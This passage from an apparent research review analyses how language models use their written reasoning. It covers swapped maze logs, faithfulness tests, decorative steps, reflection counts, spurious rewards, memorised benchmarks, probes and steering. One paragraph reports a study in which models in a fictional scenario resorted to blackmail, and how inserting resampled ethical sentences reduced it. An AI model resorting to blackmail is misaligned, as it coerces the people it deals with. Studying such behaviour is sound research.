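| Small model, mazes with loops as in training | not reported | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free mazes as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free mazes with long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |

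The small models trained with logs of the wrong maze did as well as or better than those trained with the correct logs. A program checked every step the models wrote, and none of the logs written by the models trained with the wrong logs was valid for the maze they were given. A second training run with a different random starting point gave the same ranking on the mazes with loops.

RL also raised accuracy without making the reasoning more valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues used RL on the model trained on correct logs of mazes with loops, its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

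The swapped models may do better partly because their logs don't have to match the maze, which makes them easier to write. A correct log has to follow the maze for thousands of tokens, and about a third of the logs from the models trained on correct ones contained text that the checking program couldn't parse.

I think the Qwen3-8B results point the opposite way from the others, though Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent. Training on swapped logs raised accuracy far above that of the untrained model, but training on solutions alone raised it further on four of the five maze types. (On the fifth, neither reached 1%.) Correct logs added 21 points on the mazes with long corridors. Irrelevant reasoning therefore helped the models trained from scratch but not Qwen3-8B, the one that most resembles the models in this field.

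### What learning from wrong content can mean

A model that improves after training on wrong reasoning may have learned only the form of the reasoning and score better for another reason, such as practice with the answer format. Alternatively, the form may contain a procedure the model can use. A solution that contains "1 + 1 = 3" can still show how to try an approach, check it and go back, and a model that already knows arithmetic can follow that procedure with the right numbers.

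Li and colleagues' results suggest that models learn a reasoning procedure from fine-tuning, not only a format. The model trained on shuffled steps learned the length and vocabulary of long reasoning without becoming more accurate, so those features alone can't explain the other models' gains. Training on solutions with wrong answers still produced about two thirds of the gain from training on correct ones, presumably because the steps were in a sensible order.

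The models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning provide better evidence that a model can learn form alone. Hu and colleagues found that these models matched R1's overall distribution of reasoning lengths. But the pattern of which problems got longer reasoning correlated with R1's at only 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the versions without this training. That difference could be chance.

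The small maze models fit neither explanation well. Their logs didn't describe a search of the maze, yet training with logs raised accuracy by more than 70 points. *State over Tokens* (2025) suggests a third possibility, that written reasoning stores the state of a computation in a way that needn't match what the words mean in English. The maze models could also have learned how grids work from the logs during training, without using the logs they wrote in the test. Replacing those logs with filler text would help distinguish these explanations.

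On some tasks the stored content is easy to identify. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes models that multiply large numbers step by step. Removing everything but the numbers and symbols from their reasoning had little effect, so the intermediate results mattered, not the sentences around them.

### The same solutions, one at a time

The reverse experiment keeps the content of the training examples and changes their format. In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write several solutions in parallel and then produce an answer from them. Their training set had about 6,200 problems with six solutions each. As a control, they trained the same starting model on the same data split into separate examples, each with one problem, one solution and the answer. This is close to the control that Parallel-R1 lacked.

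The control model, with a single solution per problem, averaged 48.0% over four mathematics benchmarks, slightly below the untrained model's 49.2%, so the training solutions alone did not help. ParaThinker with eight branches averaged 63.2%.

Most of that 15-point lead comes from having eight attempts. The control model scored 59.7% when it also wrote eight solutions and Wen and colleagues took the majority answer. The remaining 3.5-point lead is the better estimate of what the branching format adds, including the training in how to summarize branches. The untrained model scored 60.4% with majority voting, slightly better than the control, which reduces the lead to 2.8 points.

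Wen and colleagues also compare ParaThinker using two branches with a majority vote over two solutions, and ParaThinker's lead is larger there. But a vote between two different answers is a tie, so this comparison makes voting look worse than it is.

The control rules out the solutions themselves as the source of the gain, but to find out how the trained model uses its branches, an experimenter has to change them.

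### Editing a finished response

Most tests of this kind go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They altered a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning on eight multiple-choice tests by cutting it off early, planting a mistake and letting the model continue, replacing the whole text with dots, or paraphrasing it. If the model gives the same answer without the reasoning, it probably didn't need that reasoning to reach it.

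On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, cutting the reasoning short changed the model's answer about 44% of the time, averaged over the possible cutting points. On an easy science test, it changed the answer only 2% of the time, and the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning. A model can therefore write reasoning it doesn't need on easy questions and still depend on reasoning for harder ones.

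However, a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, had the second-highest dependence of the eight tasks, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only 1 point. The reasoning changed many answers, but it made them worse about as often as it made them better.

Planted mistakes changed more answers than cuts did on all eight tasks. Some of the difference may be chance, because the model wrote the rest of its reasoning again after the mistake, and a second attempt can end differently even when nothing is wrong. A fair estimate subtracts that variation:

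$$\text{effect} = P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{edit}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{rewrite without edit}).$$

Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain over answering directly, so the extra tokens alone didn't help this model. Later papers adjusted the test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single ellipsis, because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also uses an ellipsis but keeps the worked examples in the prompt, which may still help the model solve the problem.

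### Steps without effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, applied the idea to single steps. For each step $s$ they made an altered version $s'$ with slightly different numbers. They also made an altered version $C'$ of all the earlier steps $C$. After the step, they asked the model for its final answer and measured the probability it gave to $y^*$, its answer after the full reasoning. The score of a step is

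$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big).$$

The first difference measures whether the model needs the step when everything before it is intact. The second measures whether the step can lead to the answer when the earlier text is unreliable. Suppose a check repeats an earlier calculation. Altering the check doesn't change the probability of the answer while the original calculation is intact, but when the original is damaged, an unaltered check raises that probability from 10% to 50%. The score is then 0.2, whereas a test that altered only the check would give zero.

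Even so, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH scored 0.005 or less, as did about a third of those by Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. These steps include some in which a model appears to check its work.

The label may be too strong for early steps. A step that sets up an equation can be essential later but have no effect if the model has to answer before solving the equation. Zhao and colleagues do find that later steps score higher on average.

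They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and the model still gave mostly the same answers. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the steps that remain after the low-scoring ones are removed may already contain the result, and the model could have needed the low-scoring steps to write them.

Training on the shortened solutions is a stronger test, because the model then has to write its reasoning without the removed steps. Nemotron3-Nano-30B kept its 88% accuracy on MATH after training on 300 of these solutions. The paper reports a 66% reduction in length, but its own figures, 732 tokens before and 488 after, give a reduction of one third.

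### Four edits to a branch

The same method works for branches. In the earlier example about multiples of 3 or 5, two branches count differently and both reach 47. An experimenter can alter a branch, have the model write the summary again, and compare the new answer with the original.

| Edit | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one branch | The other branches or the model's own calculation were enough | The branch supplied something the others lacked |
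| Replace one with a branch from another problem | The summary ignored or rejected the irrelevant text | The summary used the irrelevant text, or needed the branch it replaced |
| Replace one with a copy of another | A second approach added nothing on this problem | The lost approach mattered, or the summary counts votes |
| Plant an error in one branch | The summary ignored the branch, or caught the error | The summary relied on the branch without checking it |

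If each branch covers a different case, deleting one should make the answer wrong. If the branches are alternative routes to the same answer, a good model should still answer 47 after one is deleted. Deletion is most informative when the branches disagree, because the model then has to choose between them.

If a model's answer stays correct after an error is planted in its branches, the model may have ignored the branches, or it may have checked them and caught the error. Planting the same plausible mistake in both branches, so that each ends in 46, doesn't fully separate these explanations. The wording of the new summary can help, because a model that caught the error should usually correct it or recalculate. A better check is to use problems that the model can't solve without its branches, because a model that ignores them should do badly even before the edit.

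Replacing every branch with text from other problems would be the closest equivalent to the swapped mazes. This would preserve the layout while making the content useless. If accuracy didn't fall, the content of the branches would not be helping the model reach its answers.

No published study seems to have made these four edits to a model trained to branch, although a small one could easily go unnoticed. Wu and colleagues write that the final block in NPR's responses often cross-checks the candidate solutions, and that when the answer is right, this block preserves a valid result from at least one branch. They base this on reading examples. Planting an error in one of three branches would test their claim directly.

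Among branching models, ParaThinker comes closest to altering the reasoning text, because Wen and colleagues varied when the branches stop. By default, all branches stop as soon as one finishes. With eight branches, the model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 under this rule, compared with 42.5% when every branch ran until it finished. Wen and colleagues think that keeping the branches equal in length prevents any one of them from dominating the summary.

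Alternatively, the model may just copy the finished branch's answer into the summary. The other seven branches usually have no answer yet, and the first to finish may be the most reliable. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) compared different solutions to the same problem and found that for most models the shorter ones were more often right. Deleting the seven unfinished branches would show whether they contribute anything.

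Feng and colleagues deleted branches from ordinary sequential reasoning. They used another model to find abandoned attempts in wrong solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B, then had the model that wrote each solution continue it, with the attempt either kept or removed. Each figure is the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model and abandoned attempt | Kept (%) | Summarized (%) | Removed (%) |
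|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 22.6 | 23.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1 | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5 | 25.2 | 27.3 |

Some researchers conclude that failed attempts bias the reasoning that follows, even after the model has moved on. If so, the answer can depend on a failed attempt that only does harm, so dependence alone is not evidence of a useful strategy.

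But removing an abandoned attempt also leaves the model with less of a wrong solution to continue from. Wen and colleagues found that a model recovered less often when it had to continue from more of a wrong solution. Removing an equally long stretch that wasn't an abandoned attempt would show how much of the gain comes from removing the abandoned attempt in particular. Feng and colleagues also edited only wrong solutions, so their result doesn't rule out that abandoned attempts help in solutions that succeed.

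### Unnatural text and redundant branches

The main objection to all these tests is that an edited response is unlike anything the model would write. Accuracy may then fall because the edit confuses the model, and an answer may stay the same only because the model ignored text that didn't fit. Lanham and colleagues suspected this kind of confusion when long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two tasks.

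In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning can depend heavily on where the sentence comes from. They put models in a fictional situation where the models might resort to blackmail, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into their reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had little effect on the final decision. The effect was much larger when they sampled the model repeatedly at the same point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning. In some cases this eliminated the blackmail completely.

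The same remedy should work well for branches. An experimenter can have the model write the same branch many times, so that every version is the model's own text, and compare the summaries that follow correct versions with those that follow incorrect ones. If the branches are isolated from one another, changing one leaves the others valid, because they didn't draw on it. An ordinary left-to-right model would have to rewrite the later branches. The method needs problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, and it can't produce a branch about a different problem.

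Removing a branch's plan along with the branch also makes deletion more natural. NPR lists its plans before the branches, so removing only the branch leaves a visible gap, but a response missing both still fits the format.

Redundancy is a separate objection, because a model can need at least one of two branches but do without either if the other is present. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), altering a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, which the paper attributes to models recovering the answer from other steps. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) also reports that many steps are dispensable when the model rewrites everything after a corrupted step, though only on ten questions.

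The reply is to remove branches in combination. Let $A(1,2)$ be the accuracy with both branches, $A(1)$ and $A(2)$ the accuracy with only one, and $A(\varnothing)$ the accuracy with neither. The contribution of branch 1 is then

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[A(1,2) - A(2)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[A(1) - A(\varnothing)\big].$$

If accuracy is 90% with either or both branches and 50% with neither, deleting only one doesn't change accuracy, but each still gets credit for 20 points of the 40-point difference. Zhao and colleagues' score averages two conditions for the same reason. Five branches give 32 combinations to test, which is practical because only the summary has to be regenerated for each one.

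Macar and colleagues found that models often restated an idea after it was deleted, so the researchers kept resampling until it stopped reappearing. Statements of a plan were among the hardest to remove, and removing them had larger effects. A model could also redo the count from a deleted branch when writing its summary and still arrive at 47. The answer would be unchanged, but a model that rebuilds a missing calculation when it needs one is doing more than following a layout.

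## Counts of reflection and code in reasoning

Researchers have also counted two behaviours that need no tags: reflection, in which a model rechecks or revises its own work, and writing code to solve mathematics problems. Both became more frequent during RL in well-known experiments, and later work has tested what the increases meant.

### Reflection before RL

During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent, and many readers concluded that RL had taught the model to reflect. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models, which have only been pre-trained, including the one DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. They gave each model 500 questions from the MATH training set and looked for reflection in two ways.

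The first method was a search for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", leaving out "wait" because it produced too many false positives. The second was a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which labelled whole responses. Each method made mistakes that the other could catch. The keyword search flagged a response that told the reader to increase $k$ and "check again", which was a step in trying values of $k$. The judge flagged a response that found that 496 is not a multiple of 3 and moved on to 492.

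Liu and colleagues found reflection in nearly all the base models, so RL can't have introduced it. But they counted a question as showing reflection if any of its eight responses did, which can make a rare behaviour, including branching, look common.

They also sampled 100 responses per question from R1-Zero and compared those that reflected with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the reflecting responses were no more accurate. But as with branching, a model may reflect mainly when its attempt is already going badly, so reflection could help even when the responses that use it are no more accurate.

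### One word, three trends

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models by counting its occurrences per 1,000 tokens, without a judge. In 18 RL runs from base models that lacked the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. The word usually came from training data. After fine-tuning on reasoning traces, it appeared in 13 of 14 models whose bases lacked it.

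Accuracy rose in all three of the runs below, while the count stayed near zero, more than doubled, or fell to zero:

| Model before RL | Accuracy (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, which lacked the word | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| OLMo-3-7B, which had it from late pre-training | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuned to write it | 41.0 → 77.6 | 7.52 → 0 |

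Many of the base models whose outputs lacked "wait" were Qwen2.5 models, which Liu and colleagues had found to reflect. Much of the disagreement comes from the word lists, since Qwen2.5 models tend to write "double-check" or "recheck", which a count of "wait" alone would miss.

Sampling settings also affect these counts. When Kou and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, which makes a model's word choices less random, the final OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens. Almost a third of its responses reached the length limit, probably because many of them were stuck in loops.

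To find out what the word signalled, they planted an arithmetic error in a partial solution and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. They compared the hit rate $H$ with the false-alarm rate $F$ on error-free solutions, using the standard measure of sensitivity

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve. During OLMo-3's RL, $H$ rose from 47.1% to 73.7% and $F$ from 19.9% to 25.4%, so $d'$ rose from 0.77 to 1.29. The model had become better at reacting to errors, which the word count alone couldn't show.

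Counts from judge models can also be misleading. In 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after RL, human experts found that the share containing a revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One judge model's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, although a second judge's came close to the human figures. The sample is small, but a trend based on a single judge needs checking against human labels.

### How often reflection changes the answer

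Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reflection changed a model's answer. They used a language model to find every place in a response where an answer to the problem appeared, and counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the extracted answers. Across eight reasoning models and five mathematics benchmarks, more than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

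The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because a model can't correct an answer that is already right. Counting only wrong answers is fairer. In models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, the next answer after a wrong one was right 4% to 6% of the time. *REIN* (2026), which describes a system trained to reflect and to abstain when unsure, reports a higher rate. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The net gain over all drafts was still only 1.9 points, within the 1.4 to 3.5 points that Kang and colleagues found for their eight models.

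Cutting reflection out gives a similar estimate. When they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its mean accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. These estimates don't cover mistakes the model catches before its first answer, because their method treats those corrections as part of the first try. They also found more reflection on easier benchmarks, whereas a model that reflects where it needs to would be expected to reflect more on harder ones.

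Reflective training examples helped mainly by improving the models' first answers. Kang and colleagues cut solutions off after the first through sixth answers and kept the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on the six-answer version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the one-answer version, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Examples in which reflection corrected a mistake worked no better than those in which it only confirmed the answer. A team that measured only reflection and accuracy would have seen both rise and could easily have concluded that the models had learned to correct themselves.

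d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed reflection during RL in Qwen2.5 and Llama models, with over a million responses from successive checkpoints. GPT-4o labelled a response as changing its approach only if it also contained a cue word. Such changes appeared in about 6.3% of responses, became no more frequent with training, and usually coincided with lower accuracy. The training had little effect overall, though. The main model improved from 31% to 35% on MATH-500, so a stable rate of reflection isn't very surprising.

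Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points when uncertain models were asked to reconsider. The models also got a second attempt at the problem, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, a model that rarely benefits from reflecting unprompted may benefit when prompted to reflect.

### Priming a model to check its work

The best evidence that these behaviours matter comes from an experiment that added them before RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter base models on Countdown, the number game described earlier. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

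Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in Qwen's and Llama's responses: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the difference in their performance after RL, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown examples in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed the behaviours. After the same RL, the primed Llama matched or overtook Qwen. It did equally well when every fine-tuning example ended in a wrong solution.

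Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real examples, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so extra length can't explain the gain. But placeholder text contains nothing about Countdown, whereas even a wrong solution shows how to combine the numbers and compare the result with the target. A better control would use ordinary Countdown solutions without checking or backtracking.

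A second experiment came closer to that control. The researchers trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of general mathematics text, selected either for containing the behaviours or for lacking them. Both sets were rewritten in the same format. Only the Llama model trained on text with the behaviours matched Qwen after RL. A model's habits before RL therefore probably affect how much it can gain from RL, at least on a game that rewards trial and error.

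The counts were a less reliable guide to what the models were doing. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of explicit verification would fall then, even though the model was still searching.

### Python that never runs

The clearest case of RL amplifying an existing behavior is in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in its answer and then predicts the program's output, although it cannot run code. Shao and colleagues measured this by searching responses for the word "python", which appeared in 65.0% of them before RL.

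They then ran RL with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. With coin-toss rewards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 points from 49.4%, and the share of answers with code reached 95.6%. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised accuracy by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers.

A random reward shouldn't favour any behaviour on average. Shao and colleagues attribute its effect to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Likely tokens therefore have more room to grow, which strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, the results varied from run to run, and the steady rise in code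 disappeared.

Other models didn't benefit in the same way. The last column of the table shows the results when Shao and colleagues made each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model before RL | Answers with code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Accuracy without code (%) | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy with Python opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
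| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | – | 36.8 | 36.8 | 15.2 |

(The paper also gives 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.)

OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code most often and had the lowest accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, RL with correct rewards raised accuracy and made code less frequent. Writing code can therefore help one model and hurt another that does it equally often.

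The forced opening changed more than the amount of code, so it is not a clean test of whether code helps. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers. If all its other answers had switched to code and failed, its accuracy would have dropped by less than 5 points, but it dropped by 19.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also so sensitive to prompts that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its score.

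Shao and colleagues report that 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average gain came from problems on which it switched from plain language to code, but their breakdown casts doubt on whether the switch caused the gain. Under correct rewards, accuracy on those problems rose from 27.8% to 77.8%. On problems the model answered in plain language both before and after RL, it rose from 28.2% to 88.3%. Under random rewards, the two gains were 45.1 and 48.5 points. Something else must have made many of the plain-language answers wrong, perhaps repetitive text, which Shao and colleagues found RL could also reduce.

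Rewarding the Qwen2.5-Math models only for using the word "python" improved them. Rewarding format alone also helped, but not when answers with code went unrewarded. Training on wrong labels still improved MATH-500 scores without code, so writing code probably explains part of the improvement in these models, but not all.

### Weak baselines and remembered answers

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that papers of this kind start from scores that are too low. If RL improves reasoning, they argue, the result should at least beat what a better prompt achieves for free. Scores from Liu and colleagues and from Shao and colleagues, both for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, show how much this matters:

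| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 49.4 |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 61.6 |
| The question alone, without a chat template | 69.0 |
| After RL with random rewards | 70.8 |
| After RL with correct rewards | 78.5 |

Removing the template raises the score almost as much as training with random rewards. The 2-point gap between them means little because the two teams used different settings, but training with correct rewards still raises the score clearly more than either.

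The other objection is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from NPR's developers, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that model completed none of the problems.

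They then trained the same model on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved its accuracy, but random rewards brought no reliable gain. They conclude that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorized answers. But the new problems are long calculations that leave little room for choosing a better approach, so the result doesn't rule out a change in the model's approach on MATH-500. The two explanations may also overlap. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped using code when they rewrote a benchmark problem with a different story, so the familiar wording may have prompted it to use code.

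*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data, but the objection is about the test set. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model gained from uninformative rewards on two kinds of task while almost never writing code, so neither code nor Qwen's memory can explain that result. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the cause unresolved.

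In the 2026 version of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The original version suggested that RL was bringing out useful reasoning learned in pre-training. On either account, RL can make a behaviour much more common without teaching it, and accuracy can rise at the same time for other reasons.

### What carries over to branching

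A study of branching should measure the starting model with its best prompt as well as in the new layout. Otherwise, much of the apparent gain may only be the recovery of performance lost by switching to that layout, as it was for NPR.

It should also include a second model family. Multiverse, NPR, Parallel-R1 and ThreadWeaver all started from Qwen models, so nobody knows how much their results depend on Qwen's pre-training. The choice of benchmark matters for the same reason. Given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 42% of AMC problems and 20% of AIME 2024 problems, but for none from AIME 2025. Later Qwen models may have been trained on more benchmark problems, so each model should be checked separately.

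Kang and colleagues' method would suit the test suggested earlier for late blocks, which compares the answer before a block with the answer after it. If a block opens before the model has any answer, the answer after it would have to be compared with the answers of the individual branches.

The analogy has limits, because base models already reflect and some already write code, but the tags of a parallel block are new to them. A trigger rate of 100% must therefore come from later training or the prompt, not from a pre-training habit that RL amplified. Similarly, Kou and colleagues added "wait" by fine-tuning, and RL then erased it, much as RL for accuracy removed most of Parallel-R1's blocks.

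The behavior inside the tags may predate fine-tuning, since models also explore in untagged prose. The baseline is therefore how often the starting model tried a second approach without tags, and counting those attempts requires the same careful reading as counting reflection.

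## Evidence from inside the model

All the evidence so far comes from what models write and how accurate their answers are. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations. If $h$ is the activation at one token and one layer, a linear probe estimates the probability that some property is present as

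$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ and leaves the model alone. Steering changes the activations while the model is writing, usually by adding a direction $v$ with some strength $\alpha$, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. A successful probe shows that activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Steering can show that changing the activations changes what the model does.

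### Multiverse's probing test

Yang and colleagues used a probe to test whether the activations of ordinary reasoning models predict when a parallelizable passage is about to begin. They labelled the tokens just before such passages as positive and all other tokens as negative, then trained a two-layer classifier to predict the label from the final-layer activations of QwQ-32B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The classifier did about as well as guessing. They conclude that the models "do not truly understand such parallelism" and produce it unconsciously.

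One failed probe is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the information could be in an earlier layer or at an earlier token. The label also depends on text the model hasn't written yet, since two steps are parallelizable only if neither ends up using the other's result. A model could therefore encode a plan to try two approaches without encoding the label.

The near-chance accuracy is also surprisingly low, because new steps usually begin after a full stop or a line break, which should be easy to recognize from the activations. If all other tokens are negative examples, a classifier that recognized only line breaks should beat guessing. The classifier may therefore have trained badly, or the team may have compared only similar positions.

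Multiverse-32B itself was not among the models probed, and on that model the same test would succeed too easily. Apart from a rescaling step, a language model's output layer is already a linear classifier on the final-layer activation:

$$P(\text{opening tag} \mid h) = \frac{e^{u_{\text{tag}}^\top h}}{\sum_k e^{u_k^\top h}},$$

where $u_k$ is the output layer's weight vector for token $k$. A probe just before the tag would find out only that the model was about to write it, which amounts to measuring the trigger rate one token early.

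### What a successful probe can pick up

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested Qwen3-14B on 750 questions that called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). A probe identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy, but each type came from a different dataset, so the probe might have recognized the dataset instead. The probe also used activations from the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning.

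When the team removed everything in the activations that was linearly related to the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format. But accuracy would have fallen either way, because each type of reasoning had its own dataset, and removing information about the dataset also removed information about the reasoning. The experiment shows only that the probe can't separate the two explanations. A probe for branching would have the same problem if most of its positive examples were contest problems and most of its negative ones were everyday questions.

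One remedy is to test the probe on text in another format. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes probes trained on text with numbered step labels to recognize how far a solution had progressed. When tested without retraining on one kind of free-form solution, they reached at least 84% accuracy for every step at the best layer.

Individual internal features need similar checks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a feature found by comparing reasoning text with other text may only detect words such as "wait". Strengthening such a feature can make the model write "wait" more often, which looks like more reflection. A feature that responds to a branch tag could mislead researchers in the same way.

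Even a sound probe may not find the best direction for steering. *ChainSearch* (2026) notes this about directions that predict whether a solution will succeed. An experiment on backtracking shows that the reverse can also happen.

### An old signal with a new effect

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B and a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They gave both models the same reasoning traces and computed a direction from each model's activations,

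$$v = \overline{h}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \overline{h}_{\text{overall}},$$

where the bars denote averages. Adding the base model's direction to the fine-tuned model made it backtrack more, about as effectively as the fine-tuned model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Fine-tuning seems to have connected a signal the base model already had to a new behaviour.

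The direction worked best when it came from layer 10 of 32 and from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began. Multiverse's test involved a different model and behaviour, but this result shows how much a test limited to the final layer and the last token could miss. The layer 10 direction also didn't directly raise the probability of "wait", so it did more than trigger that word. It was a poor probe, though, because it was active in much of the text and its activity didn't closely match the backtracking.

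Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", which can't show whether the extra backtracking improved the answers. Random noise also made "wait" noticeably more common, though less than their direction did.

### Learning when and learning how

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) mainly measured accuracy in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They built a hybrid in which a base model writes the text while a reasoning model processes the same text. At each token, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to identify the kind of step that should come next, such as a calculation or a check. The hybrid then adds the matching direction to the base model's activations. The base model's weights don't change, but the directions are trained to make it reproduce the reasoning model's text.

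They measure success as the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

$$\text{gap recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

In the 2026 version of the paper, steering recovers about 76% of the gap for reasoning models trained by RL, but only about 11% for those trained by SFT on another model's reasoning. The RL result is good evidence that RL mostly teaches a model when to use procedures it already has. The SFT result is more relevant to the branching models, because nearly all of them learned their format through SFT.

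The controls in the 2025 version show where the gain came from in its most successful case, Qwen2.5-32B steered by QwQ-32B on MATH500. All the steered variants include a general direction meant to capture what the reasoning model's responses have in common.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 |
| General direction only | 76.8 |
| General direction and random directions | 77.2 |
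| General direction and trained directions, chosen at random | 77.8 |
| Full hybrid | 84.4 |
| Reasoning model | 86.4 |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that both the right directions and the right timing are needed. The table supports that, but the general direction alone closes 13.4 points of the 23-point gap, more than half, without any decision about when to use a particular procedure. Choosing the right kind of step at each moment adds only 6.6 points over choosing at random.

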